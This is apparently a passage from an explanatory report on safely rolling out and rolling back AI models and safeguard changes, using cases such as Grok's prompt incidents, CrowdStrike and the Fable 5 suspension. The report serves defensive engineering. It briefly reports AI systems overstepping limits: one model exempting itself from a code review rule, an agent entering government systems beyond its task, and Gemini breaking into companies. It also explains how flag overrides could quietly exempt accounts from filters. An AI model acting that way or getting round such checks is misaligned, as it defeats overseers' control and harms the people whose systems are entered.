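The third change addressed Opus 4.7's tendency to be wordy. Anthropic told the model to write at most 25 words between uses of its tools and at most 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. During the investigation, engineers ran *ablations*, removing one line of the prompt at a time and repeating a wider set of tests than before. One of these tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the length instruction.

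The earlier weeks of testing missed this because none of the tests contained the kind of task that suffered, so running them for longer wouldn't have helped. A 3% drop is also hard to detect. If a model solves 60% of tasks and a change lowers that to 57%, engineers need about 4,200 tasks per version to detect the difference, based on the formula for comparing two rates. They need fewer if both versions attempt the same tasks and they compare the results task by task. Anthropic doesn't say how many tasks it used or whether the 3% means percentage points. The line also arrived on the same day as Opus 4.7, so anyone who noticed a change in that week's results could blame the new model.

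Outsiders found some of the evidence. Stella Laurenzo audited 6,852 session files and found that Claude was reading less before it edited code, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). InfoQ also reports a Reddit user's unconfirmed claim that the length limits stayed in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them.

Anthropic promised several new controls:

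- More staff will use exactly the version that the public has.
- Every change to Claude Code's system prompt will go through a broad set of tests for each model, with ablations to measure the effect of each line.
- New tools will make prompt changes easier to review and audit.
- Engineers will limit a change meant for one model to that model. (The length limits had also reached two models that didn't need them.)
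- Any change that might make the model less capable will get a soak period, more tests and a gradual rollout.

The last promise relies on engineers to recognise a risky change. Lowering the reasoning effort would clearly have counted as risky, but the deletion code probably would not, because its author meant it to save money without affecting the work. The promise about prompts is stronger because it applies to every change, whatever the engineer expects. Safeguards do not appear in any of the promises, though changes like these could weaken them. A model that checks requests against a policy while it reasons has less time to do so at lower effort. Deleting its reasoning would also remove any conclusion it had reached, over ten messages, that a series of innocent questions adds up to something dangerous.

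### Two changes to Grok's prompt

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to posts on the social network X. Twice in 2025, a change to its instructions made it behave badly, although the model itself stayed the same.

The first incident began at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. People who asked Grok about a baseball player's salary or a wrestling match got answers about "white genocide" in South Africa. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports xAI's explanation that someone, whom it did not name, had changed the prompt to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company as saying that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented in this incident". According to 404 Media's *Why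 Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), the behaviour lasted a few hours. xAI reversed the change but apparently never said exactly when.

A similar incident had happened in February, when Grok briefly ignored sources that said Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI blamed an employee's unapproved change to the prompt. After the May incident, the company promised checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. It also began publishing its prompts so that the public could comment on every change, IT-Online reports.

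The July incident was more serious. xAI's full account survives on a Dutch-language website, *Groks instructies*, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes much of it. At about 11 pm on 7 July, xAI updated code that prepares Grok's input. The update unexpectedly added a set of instructions that the company no longer used. By the next morning Grok was praising Hitler and posting antisemitic abuse, and xAI began to investigate. The company switched Grok off on X at 3:13 pm, just over 16 hours after the update.

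Engineers ran ablations and traced the behaviour to three instructions: not to fear offending the politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post being answered, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI found that these made Grok match hateful posts when it should have answered responsibly or refused, which is a safeguard regression by the definition used here. xAI said it switched Grok off because abuse was increasing, which indicates that users exploited the regression. The company then deleted the instructions, replayed the problem posts and threads, and added further monitoring and pre-release checks.

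Grok 4, a new model released that month, showed two more faults. For one of them, Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that Grok, when asked for its surname, searched the web and found a joke in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". xAI rolled forward, rewriting the prompt while people continued to use the product.

xAI didn't mention a staged rollout in either of its explanations. In July the company described extensive tests, including attacks by testers, for any new model before Grok uses it. It didn't say whether the code update had gone through those tests or been released to a small group first. A canary would probably have caught the May change quickly, because the fault appeared in answers to all sorts of ordinary questions, so a few hundred replies would have been enough to reveal it. The July fault depended more on what users wrote. Grok repeated one antisemitic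 trope more than 100 times in an hour, according to a letter from US senators and representatives (Rosen, Lankford, Goldman and colleagues, 2025, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*). At 1% of traffic, that would be about one post an hour, which a grader could still have flagged long before the afternoon.

A staged rollout might not have helped in May, though. Someone who can bypass a review can probably bypass a rollout too, unless the servers reject any prompt that hasn't been through both.

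Publishing the prompts did not prevent the July incident either. Willison points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending people had never appeared in the prompts xAI published, and that the company updated the public copy by hand. Readers could inspect the published file, but the code added more text before the model received the prompt. A check on prompts therefore has to examine the final text that the servers assemble. Rosen and colleagues asked xAI which checks it had introduced after May, and whether it had seen any warning signs before either update. xAI does not appear to have replied publicly.

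### CrowdStrike's content file

The best-known example of a change that skipped staged rollout comes from ordinary software. CrowdStrike's security program runs deep inside Windows to detect signs of an attack. On 19 July 2024, the company sent out a small file that crashed more than 8.5 million Windows computers, according to The Stack's *Fuzzing and staggering CrowdStrike post mortem suggests testing lessons learned*.

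CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company ran automated tests on each new version of its program, then released it to its own staff, then to early adopters, and then to everyone. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the program also received frequent content files, which described new kinds of suspicious behaviour to look for. The company regarded these files as configuration data and, after an automated validator had checked them, sent them out without the staging it used for code.

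CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the definition for this type of content, which listed 21 fields, and the program, which supplied only 20 values. This did no harm for months because the tests and the first four files had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field, so the program never tried to read the missing value. One of two new entries in the July file had a specific matching criterion in that field instead. The validator passed the entry because it was also written on the assumption that there would be 21 values. When the program tried to read the missing value, it read beyond the end of its data and Windows crashed.

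CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected only the computers that hadn't yet received it. A canary of a few thousand machines would almost certainly have revealed the fault within minutes. This is little evidence of how well canaries detect weakened safeguards, because a crash is about as easy to detect as any fault can be. CrowdStrike released its code in stages but not its data, although the data could crash the code. An AI developer makes the same distinction when it tests a new model for weeks and then edits its prompt in an afternoon.

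Since then, CrowdStrike has sent its content files to larger and larger groups of computers, with a soak period (which it calls "bake-in time") after each step. It also lets customers choose when to receive the files.

### When delay is also dangerous

CrowdStrike had a reason to hurry, because its content files describe new methods of attack and customers are exposed until the files arrive. Operators of AI products have the same reason to hurry when a new jailbreak is spreading and their engineers have written a filter rule to stop it.

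Suppose the jailbreak causes 400 successful attacks a day in the invented service. A five-day canary at 1% would let through almost 2,000 attacks before the rule reached everyone, while a two-hour rollout would let through about 33. Sending the rule to everyone at once would prevent those 33, but a fault like the one in CrowdStrike's file could then stop the whole service.

Two hours can be enough because a rule that only adds blocks is likely to do damage mostly by blocking harmless conversations or by slowing or crashing the filter, and both show up fast. A 1% canary handles about 4,200 conversations an hour, so a rule that wrongly blocks one in 100 will produce about 42 false alarms in the first hour. When a change loosens a safeguard, the harm is rare and hard to see, and waiting only inconveniences users. Operators can therefore release looser rules slowly and stricter ones quickly,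 unless the system lets answers through unchecked when the filter fails. In that case, a stricter rule that crashes the filter leaves users with no filter.

Teams rushing to make an urgent change can also rush the smaller changes around it. In December 2025, Cloudflare gradually released a change that let its firewall inspect larger requests, to protect customers from a critical flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, so engineers turned the tool off through a configuration system that had no gradual rollout. They believed this would not affect customers, but it caused a 25-minute outage that hit about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic (TechInformed, 2025).

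Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) announced in May that the company had finished a long programme to make configuration changes safer. Cloudflare had also revised its "break glass" procedures, the emergency routes around normal controls. Cloudflare (2026) traces a February outage to one of the programme's own changes, which was meant to replace a risky manual process with a safe automated one.

### The flag system as a target

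Anyone who can change a safeguard flag can remove the safeguard, either for everyone or for a single account. Removing it for a single account is harder to notice, because no canary or dashboard would register a change that affects one person in 2 million. In Statsig, an override for one user takes precedence over every other rule, so a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen password could exempt one account from the safety filter while the flag still appeared to be on for everybody.

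Coding agents may add to the danger. GPT-6 Astra exempted itself from a code review rule in one of OpenAI's simulations, and an agent that can edit flags could similarly exempt itself from monitoring. People can also turn safeguards off by mistake. A flag meant for Anthropic's own staff left the biological weapons filters off for outside contractors for 11 months.

Operators can reduce these risks by making safeguards easier to tighten than to loosen. An on-call engineer should be able to tighten a safeguard alone and explain later. Loosening a safeguard, or adding an override that exempts an account, should require a second person's approval. The servers have to enforce this rule, for example by ignoring any prompt or flag setting that the review system hasn't approved and cryptographically signed. An employee who skips the review then can't change what the servers use. Operators still need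 a way to bypass the rule in an emergency, but using it should immediately alert someone else.

Every change needs a record of who made it, who approved it, and the old and new values. The people who edit flags shouldn't be able to alter that record. Servers should also record a fingerprint of the fixed part of each prompt they send to the model. If xAI's servers had done this in July, they would have started recording an unknown fingerprint at 11 pm, and an alert could have gone out within a minute.

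Attackers outside the company can sometimes influence a flag's result without changing its settings. Statsig doesn't store facts about users, so the operator's software has to send them with each request. If a targeting rule relaxes the filter for staff, and the software doesn't verify a user's claim to be staff, anyone can get the relaxed filter. The operator should take these facts from its own records. It should also apply safeguard flags on its servers, because users can modify an app on their own device.

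Finally, the flag service can fail. Statsig's server software keeps all the rules in memory and applies them without a network connection, so a server that loses contact should keep using the last rules it received. This protects users from a sudden change, but the server also won't receive an emergency command to turn a feature off. A server that starts up during the failure has no rules and needs a default, which an engineer may have written into the code years earlier and forgotten. Safety filters should default to on, risky tools to off, and the model and prompt to the last pair that passed its tests together.

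A strict default may block legitimate work until the flag service recovers, while a lenient one lets an attacker who can overload the service switch off the filter. Engineers can find out which default they have by cutting a test server off from the flag service, restarting it, and sending it the scripted attacks.

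## Rollback triggers and what a rollback can undo

A feature flag can return all users to the baseline in seconds, but people often take much longer to agree that something is wrong. If they write the rollback trigger before the release, they can debate most of this before anyone sees results they would like to explain away.

### Writing a trigger

For the chat assistant's newly trained model in the invented service, a trigger might read as follows:

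- We count harmful answers that the grader flags and a reviewer confirms.
- We compare the canary with an equal number of randomly chosen users who stay on the baseline over the same days.
- The rollout stops if the running number from the sequential test reaches 40.
- The canary doesn't grow until each group has had 700,000 conversations, which takes a week at 1%.
- The on-call engineer can roll back alone. Only the head of safety can restart the rollout.
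- One confirmed answer in the gravest categories, such as working instructions for a nerve agent, stops the rollout whatever the statistics.

The rollout must reach the minimum sample before it can advance, but engineers can stop it sooner. If stopping also required the minimum sample, they would have to keep the rollout running even after 50 harmful answers on the first morning. Within a week, the sequential test has at best about an 80% chance of detecting a doubled rate of harmful answers.

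Whether a rollback trigger fires can depend on which earlier version the update is compared with. A rule against any increase in factual errors would have stopped OpenAI's October 2026 update to GPT-6 Luna if the baseline was the version from three weeks earlier, but not if it was the older August model. Infobae reports that the update also scored lower on OpenAI's health questions, falling from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and from 27.2 to 22.8 on a harder set. Factual errors and health scores measure quality, so they bear on safeguards only by analogy. But most updates make something worse, so whoever writes a trigger has to state in advance how large a loss they will accept.

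Stopping a rollout should be easier than restarting it, because the engineers who built the candidate want it to succeed and can nearly always find an innocent explanation for a bad number.

### When one case is enough

A single ordinary harmful answer is weak evidence that the candidate is less safe than the baseline, which would give about five such answers a day to a group of the same size. For the gravest harms, a single answer can justify a pause, because pausing a 1% canary needlessly causes little disruption, while missing a weakness could lead to deaths.

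One case can also be strong statistical evidence. Suppose the baseline gives instructions for a nerve agent once in 100 million conversations, and a 1% canary handles 500,000 conversations in five days. An equally safe candidate would have a 0.5% chance of producing at least one such answer in that time. Operators rarely know the baseline's rate this well, though, so the rule shouldn't depend on this calculation.

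To confirm a case, an expert checks that the answer would help someone do harm, and engineers check that the candidate gave it through the live product. With the rollout paused, the engineers can then send the same request 100 times to each version. A rollback will help if the candidate complies 30 times and the baseline never does, but it won't fix the problem if both comply equally often, and the operator will need another fix.

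### Alarms in Amazon SageMaker

Amazon SageMaker, a service for running machine-learning models, has such a trigger built in. According to AWS, SageMaker runs the old and new versions on separate groups of servers and moves traffic from the old to the new. The operator sets alarms in CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, that compare measurements with limits. If an alarm goes off during the soak period, SageMaker sends all traffic back to the old servers.

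AWS's *AutoRollbackConfig* allows up to ten alarms, any one of which can trigger a rollback. If each had an independent 1% chance of going off by mistake, almost 10% of sound releases would be rolled back. But an operator who sets no alarms has no automatic rollback, according to AWS's *Auto-Rollback Configuration and Monitoring*.

An alarm can require several bad readings before it goes off, which AWS's *Alarm evaluation* calls an "M out of N" rule. A rule of four bad readings out of five covers five minutes if readings come every minute, and a rule of three out of three covers half an hour if they come every ten minutes. AWS re:Post's *Understanding CloudWatch Alarm Evaluation* recommends two out of three one-minute readings as a default, because an alarm that needs only one bad reading is faster but reacts to every brief spike.

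Suppose a healthy service exceeds the limit by chance in 1% of minutes. An alarm that fires after any single minute over the limit then goes off falsely every 100 minutes on average. An alarm that fires when two of the last three minutes were over the limit does so every three and a half days, and one that requires all three does so about every two years. If a real fault pushes the service over the limit in half of all minutes, the same alarms take about two, five and 14 minutes on average to detect it. Real spikes often last several minutes, so the two stricter alarms would go off falsely more often than this.

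Operators also have to choose how an alarm handles missing readings. AWS re:Post's *Why did my CloudWatch alarm send me a notification* explains that if an alarm treats missing readings as bad, a single reading that is actually bad among them can set it off. This is a nuisance for error counts but sensible for a grader, because the rollout should stop if the grader crashes.

Harmful answers are too rare to count by the minute. Suppose an alarm instead counts confirmed harmful answers in the 1% canary each day, where the baseline's rate would give five a day and the bad change gives ten:

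| Alarm goes off at | Chance of stopping a safe candidate within 5 days | Chance of stopping the bad one within 5 days | Average time to stop the bad one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 a day | 51% | over 99.9% | 1.3 days |
| 10 a day | 15% | 98% | 1.8 days |
| 12 a day | 3% | 84% | 3.3 days |
| 14 a day | 0.3% | 52% | 7.4 days |

A limit of 12 looks reasonable here, but a fixed limit works only if the number of attacks stays steady. If a news story doubled the attacks, a safe candidate would also give ten harmful answers a day, and the alarm would usually stop it within a few days. The operator can avoid this by basing the alarm on the running number from the sequential test, which takes the control group into account.

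If no alarm goes off during a SageMaker soak period, AWS shuts down the old servers when the period ends. A weakened safeguard may take days to show up in the figures, and by then the operator can't switch back and has to redeploy the old version.

### What a delay costs

The number of successful attacks that a bad change adds before its reversal is

*A* × *s* × *d* × *T*

where

- *A* is the number of attacks per day on the whole service
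- *s* is the share of them that reach the candidate
- *d* is the rise in the attack success rate
- *T* is the number of days until everyone is back on the baseline

The invented service receives 10,000 attacks a day, and the bad change raises their success rate by 5 percentage points. Five days at 1% of traffic adds 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 5 = 25 successful attacks. Four days of full release adds 10,000 × 1 × 0.05 × 4 = 2,000.

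For a rollout in several stages, the operator adds up the harm from each stage. Five days at 1%, one day at 10% and one day at 50% give 25 + 50 + 250 = 325. More than three quarters of the harm comes on the last day, so engineers shouldn't relax the trigger once the canary has passed.

The time *T* includes noticing the problem, deciding what to do, and carrying out the reversal. Each hour at full release adds about 21 successful attacks, while a 1% canary takes five hours to add one. A team can therefore spend an afternoon investigating a doubtful alarm in a small canary, but at full release it should roll back before investigating. Reversal can be slow too. OpenAI took about a day to withdraw its GPT-4o update, and a day at full release would add 500 successful attacks in the invented service.

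The formula counts every attack equally and assumes that the number of attacks and their success rate stay constant, which they won't if news of a bypass spreads. The share *s* can also be larger than the share of users. If every attacker has ten accounts, as in the earlier example, the number of successful attacks rises from 25 to nearly 240.

### Choosing a response

A rollback is only one way to respond to a weakened safeguard. Suppose the invented service has released the bad change to everyone, and engineers notice it at once. The following table compares what happens over the next five days, with made-up but plausible assumptions about each response:

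| Response | Assumption | Extra successful attacks | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 2,500 | |
| Rollback | Takes an hour | 21 | Users lose the candidate's improvements |
| Prompt patch | Takes an hour, removes half the rise | 1,260 | Uncertain effect, may change other behaviour |
| Sending risky requests to the old model | Takes an hour, a filter recognises 80% of attacks | 520 | Depends on the filter |
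| New filter | Takes three days, then removes 99% of the rise | 1,510 | Slow, more false alarms |
| Full suspension | Takes an hour | 21 | Nobody can use the product |

Rollback works well here because the old model is safer and engineers can restore it quickly. They don't have to understand the fault first, and restoring the old model also removes any undiscovered faults in the new one. Engineers can then develop a new filter while no users are exposed.

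A prompt patch is mainly useful while engineers prepare something better. Sending risky requests to another model keeps the rest of the product running. The operator can use a broad filter to pick out those requests, because users whose harmless requests it catches still get an answer. But the other model has to be better protected or too weak to do much harm.

Full suspension works even when nobody knows what is wrong and no safe older version exists. In the invented service, it also prevents the 500 attacks a day that would have succeeded against the baseline, but it blocks 10 million conversations a day, nearly all of them harmless.

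Stopping a release before anyone has the candidate model is easier still. No AI developer appears to have announced a rollback of a live model on safety grounds since October 2026, and the best-known recent decisions to hold back models involved ones the public didn't yet have. OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned release, and on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future models, in effect an internal soak period. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a related six-week delay in training the next model as proactive, not a response to a particular danger.

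### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026 a report of a weakened safeguard led to a full suspension ordered by the US government. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon researchers found a way around its safeguards while stress-testing it, and promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day.

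On Friday the administration demanded that Anthropic fix the bypass or withdraw the model. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company got a 90-minute deadline and no earlier warning of a national security threat. But officials said they had spent nearly 24 hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, claimed Amodei had called the risk minor and refused to fix it.

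Anthropic received the export-control directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. The directive barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. Its other models stayed available.

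Anthropic considered the bypass minor. It said the Amazon researchers had essentially asked Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws in it. The model found a few simple vulnerabilities that were already known and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later reported that every other model it tested could write the same exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Many security professionals agreed that the order was unjustified. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and read Amazon's report, told *The Atlantic* that it showed ordinary defensive work, according to The Coffman Chronicle's *White House Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models Escalate Fight*. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that nearly 80 executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

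Officials believed the bypass gave access to dangerous hacking abilities. We Got This Covered, citing Politico, quotes a senior official saying the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings. Bessent had been leading the government's response to Anthropic's models, largely because hackers might use them against the financial system. Semafor's source also mentioned a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That would be a reason to restrict access, but it isn't evidence that Fable 5's safeguards were weak. Anthropic said officials had never raised the matter with it.

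Anthropic's tests are good evidence that weaker models could find the flaws in Amazon's report. They are weaker evidence of what the same method could have done with harder code, where Fable 5 can find flaws that weaker models miss. Anthropic says the method exposed no abilities unique to its strongest models, but it doesn't describe trying the method on harder targets. The government's letter contained no technical details, so outsiders can't properly check its view either.

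Anthropic then trained a new filter to recognise the behaviour in the report. It says the filter blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases an attacker may get some information, but not enough detail to help. Blocked requests go to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 already diverted risky requests to a less capable model at launch, according to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*. Anthropic says government testers who examined the old and new safeguards agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

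The 99% figure applies to the technique in Amazon's report, and an attacker can try variations. Even with the original technique, if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. The new filter also blocks more harmless requests during everyday coding and debugging, though Anthropic doesn't say how many more. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already complained that the model was too restrictive.

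The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that Anthropic promised in return to tell the government about malicious use, to search for security risks and deal with them, and to help write standards for later models.

This was an ordered suspension followed by a roll-forward, not a canary rollback, because Fable 5 was already publicly available and Anthropic repaired its safeguards instead of returning users to an earlier version.

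The two sides also had no agreed threshold for withdrawing a model. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass on four questions:

- How much more can an attacker do with it than with existing tools?
- For how many kinds of attack does it work?
- How little effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can others find the method?

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass would score low on the first two questions. It might score higher on the third, since a request to find and fix flaws takes little skill to write. The proposal doesn't yet explain how to combine the scores. Anthropic promises to start deploying countermeasures immediately once it confirms a bypass in the most severe class, such as one attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. A trigger that required such damage would come far too late, so the deadlines for less severe classes matter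 more, but the proposal gives none.

### When the old version is unsafe or unavailable

A rollback improves safety only if the old version is safer. Sometimes the old version has the same weakness, or a different one that the candidate was meant to repair. Suppose attackers have published a jailbreak that raises the baseline's attack success rate to 30%. The candidate blocks that jailbreak but has a new weakness, and its rate is 10%. Rolling back would then add 2,000 successful attacks a day in the invented service. Engineers can check for this before a rollback by running current attacks on the old version, including any published since it was last in use.

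The old version may also no longer be running. OpenAI plans to remove GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT on 23 December 2026. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date*, the company generally retires models two generations back to free computing power for newer ones. This leaves the previous generation in place, which is enough for most rollbacks. But if that generation introduced a weakness that nobody noticed until later, the last model without it may no longer be available in the product. OpenAI presumably keeps the weights, but it would have to find servers to run them.

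The system prompt, tools and filters may have changed since the old weights were last in use, so restoring only the weights could create a combination that nobody has tested. Operators should therefore save the whole configuration and keep running scripted attacks against it as long as it remains the fallback.

Business customers have a similar problem when a supplier withdraws a model. Bracy quotes a lawyer, Brian Hengesbaugh, who advises companies to plan for AI models becoming unavailable. If a company's software automatically switches to another supplier's model during an outage, it also switches to that model's safeguards, so the company should test those safeguards in advance.

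### What a rollback cannot undo

A rollback changes the answers users get next, but it can't take back dangerous instructions or private data that someone has already copied. It also leaves the candidate's answers in users' conversations. If the candidate has explained half of a dangerous procedure, that explanation appears in the restored baseline's input as its own earlier answer, which may make the baseline more likely to continue. The operator can reduce this risk by closing the affected conversations or filtering them before they resume.

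Logs help limit the remaining damage. Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days so it can study jailbreaks. An operator with such records can search for other people who used a bypass before the repair. Engineers should make sure a rollback doesn't delete the candidate's logs along with its servers.

Agents can do damage outside the product. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching healthcare spending logged in to an Australian government statistics service, then gained access to three more government systems when it met obstacles. UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests* reports that OpenAI told the authorities almost three months later. The harm was probably small, because the service held aggregate statistics rather than individual claims. But after returning the agent to an older model, someone would still have had to close its access to those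 systems and tell their owners what it had done.

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several other intrusions in 2026. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May during a test of its hacking abilities, but Google disclosed this only in September, after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*. Anthropic found its own three cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs. These incidents show that responding to an agent's mistake includes cancelling passwords, removing files and warning the victims quickly. A trigger for an agent should start that work at the same time as the rollback. The incidents mostly happened during testing and didn't follow a staged release, so they aren't evidence about how well rollbacks work.

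A developer can't recall published weights, because anyone who has downloaded the model can keep their copy, change it and pass it on. Within 24 hours of the order against Fable 5, the Chinese company Zhipu AI announced GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. aicentral, in *Investor and Informant*, points out that no government order can withdraw such models. Zhipu could publish a repaired version, and companies that run the model for others could switch to it, but an attacker with a copy of the weaker version would have no reason to switch.
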